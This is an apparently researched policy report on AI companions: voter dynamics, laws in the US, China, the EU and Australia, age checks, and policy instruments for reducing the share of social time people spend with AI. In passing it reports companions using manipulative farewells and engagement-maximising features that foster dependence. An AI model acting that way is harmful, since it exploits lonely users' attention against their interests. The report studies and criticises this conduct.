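Devoted users could still have influence on the law out of proportion to their numbers. In the British survey described earlier, 4% of adults used AI for company every day. Suppose 60% of voters mildly favoured limits on companions, and these 4% would vote against any politician who supported the limits. If few of the 60% would change their vote over the issue, a politician could lose votes by supporting limits that most voters favoured.

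Kulveit and colleagues point out that some people, out of self-interest, are already trying to reduce the stigma around relationships with AI. Their self-interest is no reason to dismiss them. A man who says his companion helps him through the night is describing his own life, and people who have never used one should consider what he says before they vote to restrict companions. He is also part of the public whose power the argument is meant to protect.

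### Agreeing on a limit and enforcing it

People may keep the power to decide and still disagree about what to do. Ngo said on Hsu's podcast that he expects political will to act on AI to keep growing, and that much will depend on how people direct it. Parents may want to protect children, religious groups may object to AI romance, and disabled users may want better companions. All of these groups can be politically active without any one law getting majority support.

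People could find it harder to agree if most of them live on state payments. Duvenaud thinks they would then compete for shares of a limited budget, partly by arguing that other ways of life deserve less. A disagreement over companions could become a dispute about whether taxpayers should fund someone's life with an AI partner. He concedes that people might instead work together for a larger budget.

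A country can also agree on a decision and have the power to make it, yet fail to enforce it. The United States banned the sale of alcohol in 1920, after amending its constitution to do so. Few democratic decisions have had broader formal support. People kept drinking, criminals supplied them, and the country repealed the ban in 1933. By then much of the public had turned against it, and poor enforcement was probably part of the reason.

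AI companions could be harder to police than alcohol. People can run freely available models on their own computers, and a general-purpose assistant can become a companion without any change to the product. But most people use whatever is convenient, so a law that covered only the largest services could affect most of the time people spend with AI, even if determined users found a way round it.

Kulveit and colleagues warn that the more value a rule makes people give up, the harder they will try to evade it. For AI companions, that value depends on what other company people have. Someone whose only regular company is an AI will have much more reason to evade a limit than someone with a full social life, who may hardly notice it.

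### When the share changes the voters

Policy may set how much of their social time people spend with AI companions, but that share may also change which policies people want. Suppose a hundred voters are choosing between banning AI companions, limiting their use to two hours a day, and leaving them unrestricted. The limit is the second choice of both the voters who want a ban and those who want no rule.

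| Favoured rule | Voters before companions spread | Voters after companions spread |
|---|---|---|
| Ban | 25 | 25 |
| Two-hour limit | 35 | 20 |
| No rule | 40 | 55 |

At first, the limit beats having no rule by 60 votes to 40, and a ban by 75 to 25. If parliament acts at that point, fewer people grow attached to a companion, and the majority for the limit may last. If parliament waits, fifteen of the moderate voters come to rely on their companions, and having no rule wins by 55 to 45. The same hundred people could therefore live contentedly with or without the limit, because either policy would shape their preferences in its favor.

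Both results are democratic, so counting votes can't settle which one better reflects what people want. The later voters know what life with a companion is like, which is a good reason to trust their judgement. But some of them may have forgotten how to live without one, or may have fewer friends to go back to. People who grow up with AI companions will have no earlier life without them to use as a comparison.

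This creates a problem for one of Goldstein and Salib's better arguments. They point out that voters don't need to know the best policy in advance, because they can notice when things are going badly and vote the government out. That works well for inflation or a lost war, but less well for a change that makes people lonelier and also gives them something comforting, because they may blame the loneliness on something else and vote to protect the comfort.

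The effect may not always favour companions. Many smokers want to quit, and some support restrictions on smoking because they know how hard quitting is. If heavy users come to want AI company more while enjoying it less, as some participants did in the trial by Kirk and colleagues, they may vote for limits. In Elon's poll, most people expected AI companionship to increase isolation and loneliness, so opposition could grow along with use.

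Kulveit and colleagues warn that if a government protects culture by deciding which cultural influences are acceptable, it also gains power over how citizens understand the world. A ministry that could decide which AI friends people may have, and what the AIs may talk about, could also stop the AIs from criticising the ministry.

Waiting for better evidence would avoid some mistakes but could make others harder to correct. David Collingridge's *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) argues that a new technology is easiest to change early, when people know least about its effects. By the time they understand those effects, so much depends on the technology that it is hard to change. As long as few adults turn to AI for company every day, a government can act without taking away most people's main source of company. But a generation of teenagers may have grown up with AI companions before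 researchers know how ten years of use affects people.

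## What do existing laws require of AI companions?

None of the main laws on AI companions limits how long an adult can spend with one. Most deal with self-harm, deception or the protection of children. China's rules come closest to addressing the time adults spend. They forbid companies from aiming to replace users' social lives and require them to remind users of the time every two hours. These rules have also had the largest visible effect on adults, because several Chinese companies closed their companion services to comply.

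### California and New York

New York's AI companion law, *New York Senate Bill S3008C* (2025), has been in force since November 2025. An operator must make reasonable efforts to detect when a user expresses suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and must refer that user to a crisis service. It must also tell every user that they are not talking to a human, at the start of a conversation (though once a day is enough) and then at least every three hours.

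California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), which took effect in January 2026, requires operators of companion chatbots to have a protocol against content that encourages suicide or self-harm, and to publish the details. They must tell adults that a chatbot is artificial only if a reasonable person could mistake it for a human. If an operator knows that a user is a minor, it must always tell the user that the chatbot is artificial, remind them at least every three hours to take a break, and take reasonable measures against sexual images and suggestions.

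The bill originally did more to address how much time people spend with chatbots. The version that the California Senate Judiciary Committee analysed required operators to take reasonable steps to prevent chatbots from giving rewards at unpredictable intervals or encouraging people to use them more. It also required the three-hour notices for all users. The rule on engagement was still in the bill in July 2025, according to an analysis of the amended version, California Legislature's *SB 243* (2025). By the time Governor Gavin Newsom signed the law in October, legislators had dropped that rule and limited the three-hour notices to minors.

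On the same day, Newsom vetoed AB 1064, a bill that would have kept children away from chatbots foreseeably capable of certain harms, such as encouraging self-harm. He feared it could lead to a complete ban on children's use of companion chatbots.

Less than a year later he signed SB 1119, a stricter law for minors that OpenAI supported. It is named after Adam Raine, a Californian teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after conversations with ChatGPT. Lecher (2026) reports in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* that the law sets time limits for minors and requires operators to alert parents when a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm.

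In April, while the bill was still before the legislature, a California State Senate press release listed the time limits alongside default settings and parental controls, so the limits may be defaults that a parent can change rather than a fixed cap. That version also included annual risk assessments, measures against flattery and isolation, and restrictions on advertising to children and on the use of their data. Most Californian laws take effect on the 1 January after the governor signs them (GovBuddy, 2026), so SB 1119 probably won't affect how much time people spend with AI companions before 2027.

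Governor Kathy Hochul signed a second New York law on 28 October 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January. The law, New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026), lists twelve kinds of "unsafe AI companion features" that operators may not provide to minors. A chatbot may not claim to have feelings or to have a personal relationship with the child, flatter the child, make emotional appeals, or ask unprompted questions about the child's emotions. It also may not encourage secrecy or tell the child to withdraw from other people.

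One of the twelve prohibits a chatbot from using anything personal that a child told it more than twelve hours earlier or in any previous session. If a 15-year-old mentions on Monday that her grandmother is ill, she will have to explain it again on Tuesday. This makes the AI worse company, so teenagers who readily accept AI in place of friends would probably spend less time with it. Those who use it for something friends don't provide might spend more, because they would have to repeat themselves.

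Other parts of the law are hard to interpret. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a data protection nonprofit, told ABC News that several categories are broad or undefined (*New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*, 2026). For example, if a chatbot tells a student that her question is excellent, that might count as flattery, and if it says it prefers the second draft of her essay, that might count as a personal opinion. A cautious company could respond by making its assistant cold and impersonal with every teenager.

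MultiState's *New York Passes Sweeping AI Legislation Targeting Chatbots and Pricing* (June 2026) mapped companion laws and bills across the country and described a shift from regulating AI developers towards regulating particular uses of AI.

### China

China's Interim Measures on human-like AI services took effect on 15 July 2026. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, issued them with four other government bodies. The measures apply to services that imitate a person's character, way of thinking and communication style to provide continuing emotional interaction.

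Under the Measures, companies may not aim for their service to replace social interaction, control users' psychology or induce addiction. They also may not please users so much that they cause emotional dependence and damage users' relationships with other people. When a company finds that a user shows signs of dependence or addiction, it must display prominent reminders that the replies come from an AI.

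Under China's rules, every user must receive a reminder about the time after every two hours of continuous use. Some English accounts obscure this. For example, Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) lists the reminder as a duty towards users who show signs of dependence, but the rules contain no such condition.

The final Measures are milder than the draft, which the government released at the end of 2025. The draft would have required companies to prompt people to take a break after two hours and barred them from offering older people an imitation of their relatives, according to Mayer Brown (2026). The final Measures call only for users to pay attention to how long they have been talking, and encourage companies to develop companionship for older people.

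The rules for minors are much stricter. Companies may not offer anyone under 18 a virtual partner or relative, and they need a parent's consent to provide other human-like services to children under 14. They must also build a mode for minors in which parents can receive safety alerts, block particular characters and restrict spending. This mode must offer time limits, but the Measures do not specify a number of hours.

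The Chinese government's worry about children comes partly from a 2025 survey of more than 8,500 minors. *China introduces rules to rein in AI companion bots* (2026), from the state news agency Xinhua, reports that over 20% wanted to chat only with AI and not with real people. Agreeing with such a statement in a questionnaire is very different from avoiding people in practice, but the figure understandably alarmed officials.

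### Europe, Australia and the US federal government

The European Union has no law written for AI companions. Its AI Act has banned some manipulative AI since February 2025, including systems that exploit people's age, disability or social situation in ways likely to cause significant harm. Since August 2026, companies have also had to tell people when they are dealing with an AI, unless it is obvious. A companion that pleads with a lonely user not to leave might break the ban on manipulation. A regulator would have to show that the pleading distorted the user's behaviour and was reasonably likely to cause significant harm, and long conversations alone would not prove this.

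In November 2025 the European Parliament passed a non-binding resolution calling for a minimum age of 16 for social media and AI companions, or 13 with parental consent.

Australia's child-safety codes have applied to companion chatbots since March 2026. Services that can produce sexual content or material encouraging self-harm must check users' ages and keep that material from children. The codes deal with content, so a 14-year-old can still talk all evening to a companion that avoids those subjects.

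The best-known federal proposal in the United States is the GUARD Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in October 2025. The original bill would ban AI companions for minors, require age checks, and make chatbots remind users every 30 minutes that they are not human. A year later, ABC News reported that Congress was doing little to regulate AI.

The federal government may also try to block state AI laws. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge them in court. The order also called for a federal law that would override many state rules, but not those on child safety. New York's required notices to adults would therefore be more likely to be overridden than its law for minors.

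| Law or proposal | Status in December 2026 | Who enforces it | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York companion law | In force since November 2025 | State attorney general | Up to $15,000 a day |
| California SB 243 | In force since January 2026 | Injured users, through lawsuits | Actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater |
| California SB 1119 | Signed in September 2026 | Public prosecutors; children and parents, through lawsuits | Includes compensation for harm |
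| New York law for minors | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | State attorney general | Up to $25,000 per violation, plus damages |
| China's Interim Measures | In force since July 2026 | Cyberspace Administration and other agencies | Up to 200,000 yuan (about $30,000), or closure of the service |
| EU AI Act | In force in stages | Mainly national authorities | For banned manipulation, up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover |
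| Australia's codes | In force since March 2026 | eSafety Commissioner | Up to A$49.5 million |
| GUARD Act | Proposed | US attorney general | Up to $100,000 |

China's largest fine equals about two days of New York's maximum daily penalty. That is trivial for a company like ByteDance, but the same authorities can order the service to close, and this threat gives the company a much stronger reason to comply.

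### Which products count as companions?

Most people who use AI for company use general-purpose assistants such as ChatGPT, so a law that covered only apps sold as companions would miss them. Whether a law covers these assistants therefore matters more for AI's share of social time than most of the law's requirements.

California's SB 243 defines a companion chatbot by what it can do. The law covers any AI system that gives human-like responses and "is capable of meeting a user's social needs", including by sustaining a relationship over several conversations. Its exceptions include bots used only for purposes such as customer service, productivity or technical help. The law probably covers ChatGPT, even for people who use it only for help with spreadsheets, because it can remember its users and discuss almost any subject.

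New York's first law depends more on design. It defines an AI companion as a system designed to simulate a lasting human relationship by remembering past conversations, asking unprompted emotional questions, and keeping up a dialogue about personal matters. A system seems to need all three features to qualify, so a company could argue that an assistant that never asks how its user is feeling falls outside the law, even if the user considers it a spouse. The law also excludes systems "primarily designed and marketed" for efficiency, research or technical assistance, and makers of general-purpose assistants could argue that this exclusion covers them.

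The new law for minors closes both gaps. It covers any generative AI that converses in ordinary language and adapts to what the user says over time. An assistant for research or office work is exempt only if it cannot respond on other topics, so a homework tool that can also discuss a pupil's breakup must comply.

China's Measures cover services that provide continuing emotional interaction. The draft left it unclear whether this meant only companions or nearly all chatbots, which Carnegie Endowment (2026) considered critical to how burdensome the rules would be. The final text excludes customer service, question answering, work assistants, education and research only where they do not involve continuing emotional interaction. A work assistant that someone confides in every night could therefore still fall under the Measures, and the company may not know which users do this.

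*Harmful Traits of AI Companions* proposes a broader definition, which covers any AI that provides companionship, whatever its designer intended. The AI share counts social time in a similar way. The definition would be difficult to use as a legal test, because one customer's behaviour could turn a product into a companion, and the company would have to read that customer's conversations to find out.

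#### Models on a user's own device

These laws place duties on whoever provides the service, so they apply only when there is a provider. A company that sells a companion app that runs entirely on the customer's phone still makes the companion available, so it would probably count as an operator in California and New York. However, it would be harder for the company to detect a crisis without sending private messages back to its servers.

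Someone who downloads a freely available model and writes a personality for it is both the user and, in effect, the operator, so nobody else is there to remind her how long she has been using it. A regulator might try to treat the model's developer as the provider, but a raw model has no companion character or memory, and the developer can't recall copies that people already have. China's Measures require app stores to check that companion apps have completed their safety assessments, which helps with ordinary apps but not with files downloaded elsewhere.

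Few people go to this trouble now. The gap could grow if phones become able to run good models easily, or if strict rules make the large services much less appealing.

### Reminders, limits and goodbyes

The most common rule about time requires reminders, but they come late. The table shows when the first timed reminder would appear in an unbroken conversation and what the AI share would be by then for someone who also has an hour of human company that day.

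| Law or proposal | Who receives it | What the reminder tells them | First timed reminder | AI share by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GUARD Act (proposed) | All users | The chatbot is not human | 30 minutes | 33% |
| China's Interim Measures | All users | Pay attention to the time | 2 hours | 67% |
| New York companion law | All users | The chatbot is not human | 3 hours | 75% |
| California SB 243 | Known minors | Take a break; the chatbot is not human | 3 hours | 75% |

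People can spend most of their social time with AI every day without seeing a reminder. The California and New York laws don't specify how long a pause must be to end a conversation, and the Chinese rule counts only continuous use. Someone who talks to a companion for an hour at breakfast, an hour at lunch and two hours in bed could spend 80% of their social time with AI and get no reminder, except possibly one in China.

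New York's required reminder tells users only that they are not communicating with a human, which almost anyone who has chosen an AI companion already knows. It doesn't have to mention how long they have been talking. The governor's office described the notices as a way to interrupt people during long sessions, according to Flack Broadcasting's *Governor Hochul announces safeguards for AI companions operating in New York State* (2025), and an interruption might make some people notice how late it is.

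China is also the only one of these jurisdictions with a specific rule about what happens when an adult tries to leave a conversation. Companies must provide an easy way to leave and stop the service promptly when a user asks to exit, including by a spoken command or a keyword. They may not obstruct the exit by continuing the conversation. This seems to forbid most of the manipulative farewells that De Freitas and colleagues found. Those farewells add only seconds to the average conversation, so the rule protects people from an unpleasant tactic but doesn't much change the share of social time they spend with AI.

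Detecting dependence could matter more, since a small group of heavy users accounts for much of the time spent with AI companions. American laws now in force require companies to look for signs of suicidal thoughts, but only China's rules require companies to respond to signs of dependence in adults. The Measures don't define those signs. A company could count hours or look for people who mention having nobody else, but a housebound man who talks to an AI for three hours a day may have nobody better to talk to. The required response is also weak. A pop-up reminding him that he is talking to a machine gives him no reason to do something else if he already knows that.

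### Age checks and privacy

Rules for minors work only if companies know which users are minors. SB 243 applies its stricter duties to users the company knows are under 18, but it doesn't require companies to find out users' ages, which gives them a reason not to ask. Another California law, AB 1043, is due to reduce this problem from January 2027 by requiring operating systems to pass users' age groups to apps.

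New York's law for minors takes the opposite approach. Operators may provide the prohibited features only after confirming by an approved method that the user is not a minor. Adults who refuse the check, including those who already have an AI companion, will therefore get the version meant for children, without flattery, expressions of feeling or long-term memory. Although legislators wrote the law to protect children, it may affect adults' time with AI companions more than any other American rule.

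Until the attorney general issues detailed rules, companies must offer more than one way to check age. Users can declare that they are minors, but not that they are adults. At least one method must either work without government identification or keep the user anonymous to the operator. LaCasse also notes in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill* that companies must delete the age data after checking. These protections are sensible because a company could otherwise store customers' identity documents alongside their private conversations.

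Every method has drawbacks. Identity documents can leak. In 2025, an attack on a contractor for the chat service Discord may have exposed about 70,000 users' identity photos. Estimating age from a face avoids documents but makes mistakes around the age of 18, where they matter most. In January 2026, OpenAI began estimating ChatGPT users' ages from how they use the service. Most adults don't have to do anything, but the company has to analyse people's behaviour, and adults it mistakes for teenagers have to submit a selfie or a document to correct the error.

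People in China have less anonymity to lose, because other regulations already require companies to verify users' real identities. Companies must also collect users' ages and the details of a guardian or emergency contact.

Some companies have restricted minors' use more than any law required. Character.AI ended open-ended chats for under-18s in late 2025, before SB 243 took effect. In January 2026 Meta announced that it would suspend teenagers' access to its AI characters while it built a new version. In September 2025 OpenAI added parental controls to ChatGPT that let parents set hours when a teenager can't use it. This limits time directly, but only if parents set it up and teenagers agree to link their accounts.

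### Enforcement and its effects

Neither California nor New York appears to have announced a penalty under its companion law yet. The largest American case relies on older state consumer protection laws, which eight states accused OpenAI in an October 2026 lawsuit of violating by harming children and deceiving adults, ABC News reports. The clearest European penalty also came under an older kind of law. Italy's data protection authority fined Luka, the maker of Replika, €5 million in 2025 for handling personal data without a proper legal basis and failing to check users' ages.

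Regulators have also been gathering information. In September 2025, the US Federal Trade Commission ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Character.AI, to explain how their companion products affect children and how they make money from users' engagement. The following month, Australia's eSafety Commissioner sent four companion companies legal notices asking how they protect children. Neither step by itself limited how much people could use AI companions.

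The Chinese rules had a large effect before regulators fined anyone. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *China's AI companion rules force Doubao, Qwen shutdowns* that in early July, ByteDance's Doubao and Alibaba's Qwen were withdrawing the custom characters users had created. Tencent's Yuanbao suspended similar features. The companies may have decided that policing huge numbers of characters was not worth the trouble, because each character could encourage dependence in its own way and companions are not the companies' main business.

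Some of the people who lost companions were adults whom the Measures would have allowed to keep them. Li Linlin, a 24-year-old woman, had exchanged about 700,000 words with her AI boyfriend over two years. She cried for days after the service closed and never got to say goodbye, according to Associated Press' *Chinese users of AI companions bereft after government tightens regulations* (2026). Their exchanges averaged fewer than a thousand words a day, or perhaps twenty minutes of typing and reading, which is far below the threshold for the two-hour reminder.

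The Measures require companies to give notice before they end a service, but as her case shows, notice doesn't preserve the character or give the user a way to move him elsewhere. Users do have the right to copy their chat history, so some may have rebuilt their companions in another app.

Chen Liang, a Chinese legal scholar who heads a university school of AI law, expects the rules to move companies away from maximising engagement and towards healthier products, according to Economic Information Daily's *New Regulations on the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services Take Effect* (2026). That could happen if companies return with redesigned companions. If they stay out of the market, people who want an AI companion will probably turn to smaller apps or ordinary assistants.

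No published figures seem to show whether any of these laws changed how long people talk to AI, or whether the Chinese users who lost their companions then saw more of other people. The closures would make a useful natural experiment, because they happened on a known date and for reasons unrelated to any one user's life. Chinese companies with more than a million registered users or 100,000 monthly users must already state in their safety assessments how long people use their services. The assessments go to provincial regulators, and the Measures don't require anyone to publish them. California will start publishing data from operators' annual reports after July 2027, but the reports will cover crisis referrals and suicide protocols, not hours of use.

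## Which policies could change the share, and should a state use them?

Supporting human contact is probably the best way for a state to lower AI's share of adults' social time, though few studies have measured how much more time people spend together as a result. Time caps can reduce children's use of large services that check identity strictly. Extending the caps to adults would greatly reduce privacy and hurt isolated people most. A state has good reason to ban manipulative design for everyone, but little reason to aim for a particular share.

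### Five instruments and one example

A government can lower the AI share by reducing the time people spend with AI (A) or by increasing the time they spend with each other (H). Time caps, taxes, design rules and age limits reduce A, but they raise H only if people use the freed time to see each other. Meeting places, clubs, transport, shorter working hours and help with caring for relatives can raise H directly.

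Suppose a man spends 60 minutes a day with an AI companion and 60 with people, so his AI share is 50%. The table compares a 30-minute cap on AI with a policy that gives him 30 more minutes of human company.

| What happens | Minutes with AI | Minutes with people | AI share | Total company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No policy | 60 | 60 | 50% | 120 |
| Cap; he watches television instead | 30 | 60 | 33% | 90 |
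| Cap; half the lost time goes to people | 30 | 75 | 29% | 105 |
| Cap; half the lost time goes to an uncapped service | 45 | 60 | 43% | 105 |
| 30 more minutes with people; AI unchanged | 60 | 90 | 40% | 150 |
| 30 more minutes with people, taken from AI | 30 | 90 | 25% | 120 |

The cap lowers his share more than the extra human company does, unless he switches to another service or the extra time with people replaces time with AI. But he has less company in total under the cap, and a government that looked only at the share would prefer the cap anyway.

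For heavy users with little human company, by contrast, adding time with people lowers the share more than cutting the same amount of AI time. A woman who spends two hours a day with AI and 15 minutes with people has an AI share of 89%. Cutting 30 minutes of AI lowers it to 86%, while adding 30 minutes with people lowers it to 73%.

| Instrument | How it could lower the share | How it could fail | Main cost |
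|---|---|---|---|
| Time cap | Ends AI use at a daily limit | People use a second service or another person's account | Identity checks and lost company |
| Tax or higher price | Makes extra hours less attractive to users or companies | People move to untaxed services | Falls hardest on poor users |
| Design rules | Remove features that prolong use | Companies invent features the rules don't cover | Some users lose features they like |
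| Age limit | Removes most AI company from one age group | Children give false ages | Age checks for adults too |
| Support for human contact | Adds time with people and makes it easier to arrange | People don't come, or see other friends less | Public money |

A tax could work without making companions expensive. Based on figures in Character.AI's bankruptcy filings, the company earned between a third of a cent and 1.4 cents from advertising for each hour of chat, depending on how many of its monthly users were active each day. With a tax of two cents an hour, the company would lose money on every extra hour of free use and have no reason to prolong it. The tax for someone who talked for two hours a day would be $1.20 a month, which a subscription could easily cover. The tax would have to rise if advertising became more profitable. For general-purpose assistants, somebody would also have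 to separate hours of companionship from hours of work.

People also avoid taxes by buying elsewhere. When Philadelphia taxed sweetened drinks in 2017, sales at large shops in the city fell by 51%, according to a 2019 study led by Christina Roberto. Extra sales just outside the city offset part of this, leaving a net fall of 38%. Switching to a foreign companion app is easier than driving to another town to buy drinks, though people who are attached to a particular companion may not want to switch.

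Design rules are easier to enforce without invading privacy. A regulator can open test accounts and see how a companion responds to a goodbye, much as De Freitas and colleagues did, without reading a real user's messages. Since manipulative farewells add so little time, rules on unprompted messages or memory might lower the AI share more than rules on farewells would, but the size of their effect is unknown.

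Making AI companions worse could increase the share of social time people spend with them. In the earlier model of how people divide their time, lower AI quality reduces the AI share only if people readily accept AI in place of human company. Making human company easier to arrange reduces the share in every case.

### Limits on gaming in China and South Korea

From November 2019, China let people under 18 play online games for only 90 minutes a day, or three hours on public holidays, and not at all between 10 p.m. and 8 a.m. In September 2021 it cut this to one hour a day, from 8 to 9 p.m., and only on Fridays, weekends and public holidays.

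In *No evidence that Chinese playtime mandates reduced heavy gaming*, Zendle, Flick and colleagues (2023) tested the 2019 limit using records from Unity, whose software many developers use to build games. The data covered 7.04 billion hours of play on about 2.4 billion Chinese accounts, from 11 weeks before the rule to 11 weeks after. The share of accounts playing heavily in an average week, defined as more than four hours a day, six days a week, rose from 0.77% to 0.88%. Average play rose from 1.64 to 1.76 hours a week. Countries such as Poland and Sweden had larger increases in heavy play over the same weeks, so the limit probably didn't cause the rise. Play increased again after the stricter limit of 2021.

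This is weaker evidence against caps than it seems, because the data don't include players' ages and adults do most of the playing. Tencent, China's largest games company, reported that minors accounted for 6.4% of the time people spent on its games in China in September 2020. If the proportion was similar in Unity's data, ending all play by minors would have cut the total by only about 6%, and a normal rise in adults' play could have hidden the drop. Zendle and colleagues acknowledge this problem, but still think the most plausible explanation is that the policy was ineffective. Children could borrow adults' accounts, and thousands of small developers may have been unable to check ages.

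The effect appears large in Tencent's own figures. Minors' share of play time on its games fell to 0.7% in September 2021, according to Yicai Global's *China's Policy to Stop Gaming Addiction in Minors Is Working*. In the last quarter of that year, minors spent 88% less time on them than a year before, Game World Observer reports. Tencent required players to log in under their real names and used facial recognition to catch children playing on their parents' accounts. A child who got past these checks would count as an adult, so the true fall was probably smaller.

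The cap may well have worked at Tencent and failed at smaller companies. A cap on AI companions could likewise strictly limit use of the large services but barely limit use of small apps or models that people run themselves. Children might also find something else to do alone. The China Project's *China declares underage gaming ban effective* (2022) warned that it might be too soon to call the ban a success, since children were still "stuck on screens".

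South Korea instead imposed a curfew, which from November 2011 barred children under 16 from playing online computer games between midnight and 6 a.m. *Effect of the Online Game Shutdown Policy on Internet Use* (Choi, Park and colleagues, 2018) compared these children with older teenagers, using annual surveys of about 244,000 young people in total. In 2012 the curfew reduced the younger group's internet use by 3.6 minutes a day relative to the older group's. By 2014 the difference was about one minute and could have been due to chance. The curfew had no effect on internet addiction or on sleep, which it was meant to protect.

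The study measured all internet use, so children may have played fewer games at night but spent the time on other websites. Bahk's *Korea to lift game curfew for children* reports that the government decided to drop the curfew after ten years because it was outdated and had no positive effect. From January 2022, parents could choose time limits instead, according to Ungovr's *South Korea*.

A night curfew seems especially badly suited to AI companions. A lonely teenager who lost access at 2 a.m. would be unlikely to call a friend, because almost nobody else is awake then. She might sleep more, which would be a good reason for the rule, but the Korean results give little evidence that she would.

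### Australia's age limit for social media

Since 10 December 2025, Australia has required social media companies to take reasonable steps to stop children under 16 from having accounts. The eSafety Commissioner, the country's online safety regulator, considers the law to cover ten platforms, including YouTube, TikTok, Instagram and Snapchat. Companies face fines of up to A$49.5 million, and the government plans to double the maximum, according to Xinhua's *Social media use among Australian under-16s falling since ban implemented* (2026).

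eSafety's *Platforms restrict access to 4.7 million under-16 accounts across Australia* (2026) reports that companies removed access to about 4.7 million accounts in the first half of December. The number of children who stopped using the platforms may be smaller, because a child can have several accounts, open a new one, or watch videos without one.

eSafety's *Early days, early insights* (2026) followed 803 children aged 10 to 15, surveying them before the law took effect and again three months later.

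| Measure | Before | Three months later |
|---|---|---|
| Had an account on a restricted platform | 52.4% | 42.1% |
| Used a restricted platform in the past four weeks | 85.9% | 81.5% |
| Used messaging services at least daily | 40.5% | 52.3% |
| Played online video games every day | 26.4% | 29.0% |
| Had used social media without their parents knowing (among users) | 23.3% | 33.3% |

Children used social media about as often as before. Of those who still had an account, half said a platform hadn't yet asked them to confirm their age, and only 7% had used a VPN, which hides a user's location, to get round the rule. The law therefore hasn't had a fair test yet, but it shows that a legal duty and large fines don't guarantee quick compliance.

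A smaller study in *The BMJ* surveyed 408 people aged 12 to 17, mostly in New South Wales. BMJ Group reported in June 2026 that over 85% of those under 16 were still using the restricted platforms after three months. Daily use fell from 78% to 69% among 14- and 15-year-olds, but rose from 80% to 89% among older teenagers, whom the law doesn't cover. The law may therefore have reduced daily use among 14- and 15-year-olds by more than nine percentage points. But it made no visible difference to daily use among 12- and 13-year-olds, and these groups are small.

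Children in the eSafety survey spent no more time with friends in person, and their use of AI chatbots and companions didn't change measurably. The rise in messaging may mean slightly more human company, since this report counts messages between friends as social time. But the first survey was around the start of the summer holidays and the second was in March and April, and there was no comparison group. The rise in messaging also appeared only among girls, who used social media as often as before.

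The law may have changed what children consider normal. The share who thought most people their age used social media fell from 85% to 74%, and fewer thought that children without it were missing out. One 10- to 12-year-old said the law "took the pressure off having what everyone else has". If this lasts, an age limit could help children who would rather not use a product but don't want to be the only one without it.

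This benefit would probably be smaller for AI companions, because a child can refuse one without losing touch with friends. A child who loses a companion is also less likely to replace it with people. Someone who loses Instagram can message the same friends on WhatsApp, but a companion doesn't connect the child to any friends they could contact elsewhere.

Other governments are considering restrictions before the longer-term results are in. *From Phreaking to Sneaking* (2026), a study of how children get round age checks, notes that the Australian law is already influencing debates in Britain, France and Germany. *Assessing Age Assurance Technologies* (2026) lists Denmark, Portugal and Austria among the countries planning bans.

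### Could caps work for adults?

The gaming and social media rules all exempt adults, so they give little direct evidence on whether adults would obey a cap. Adults have their own phones, bank cards and identity documents, and no one at home can enforce a cap on them.

A cap would also have to apply across services. If each service had its own limit of an hour a day, someone who used three could talk to AI for three hours. Enforcing a combined cap would require a shared record of when every adult talks to AI and for how long. For general-purpose assistants, someone would have to decide which conversations were for company. A program could do this, but it would have to read, for example, a woman's messages about her divorce to work out whether she wanted comfort or legal advice.

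A voluntary limit would avoid most of these problems. In Britain, people who want to stop gambling can register with GAMSTOP, a free service that bars them from all licensed gambling websites for six months to five years. A similar scheme could let people set a daily limit across all the large companion services, with a delay before they could raise it. Only people who joined would have to share their data. It could appeal to users like those in the trial by Kirk and colleagues who came to want AI company more while enjoying it less. It would do nothing for people who are content with their use, but the case for limiting their use is weaker.

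### Programmes that bring people together

Julia Freeland Fisher, who studies human connection at the Clayton Christensen Institute, argues that society needs to increase in-person contact and slow demand for AI companions by addressing loneliness directly. In *Heart & Soul*, a collection of expert essays from Imagining the Digital Future, she criticises society for telling lonely people to become less lonely on their own. Her proposal is sensible, but its success depends on whether programmes can produce more contact.

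Free transport has some of the best evidence. England gave older people free bus travel, and *Public transport policy, social engagement and mental health in older age* (Reinhard et al., 2018) compared people just before and after they became eligible. Eligible people used public transport more, and those who travelled more because of the pass were less lonely and more likely to have regular contact with friends and their children. People don't have to admit to being lonely to get the pass, which may help explain why they use it.

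Clubs can help too. In *A Community Choir Intervention to Promote Well-Being Among Diverse Older Adults*, Johnson and colleagues randomly assigned 12 senior centres in San Francisco, with 390 participants, to start a choir at once or six months later. After six months, the singers were less lonely and more interested in life than those still waiting, but their memory and physical health were no better.

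The choir met for about 90 minutes a week, or 13 minutes a day. If someone with an hour each of AI and human company a day joined, their AI share would fall from 50% to 45%. If they had only 15 minutes of human company, it would fall from 80% to 68%. These figures assume that the choir replaces neither time with friends nor time with AI. A few singers will presumably also start meeting for coffee, which could eventually lower their AI share more than the rehearsals do.

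Short phone calls can reduce loneliness. Kahlon and colleagues (2021) randomly assigned 240 adults in Texas, most of them older people who received meals at home, to regular calls from young volunteers or to no calls. After four weeks, loneliness on a 3-to-9 scale had fallen by about one point more in the group that received calls. The callers had only brief training. This is the kind of company an AI could most easily provide, but a state could also provide it fairly cheaply through human callers.

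Where people spend their day affects who becomes friends. In *Proximity can induce diverse friendships* (2021), Rohrer, Keller and Elwert randomly assigned seats to 2,966 Hungarian schoolchildren. Sitting next to each other raised from 15% to 22% the chance that two pupils would name each other as friends. Changing a seating plan costs nothing, and for most children it would be far less intrusive than an age check.

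Shorter working hours would give people more time to socialise, but friends need to be free at the same time. *Time as a Network Good* (Young and Lim, 2014) found that unemployed Americans, like those with jobs, felt much better at weekends, even though they had no work to escape. Part of the reason was that they spent more time with friends and family, who were then off work. A common day off should therefore do more for friendship than letting everyone choose their own, though hospitals and shops would still need staff.

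The wider evidence is less encouraging. *A Meta-Analysis of Interventions to Reduce Loneliness* (Masi et al., 2011) combined 20 randomised trials. Programmes that mainly gave people more opportunities for contact reduced loneliness by only about 0.06 standard deviations. Those that helped people change negative expectations about others reduced it by about 0.6, though only a few trials tested this. A lonely man who expects to bore everyone may not go to a new club, or may go once and leave early.

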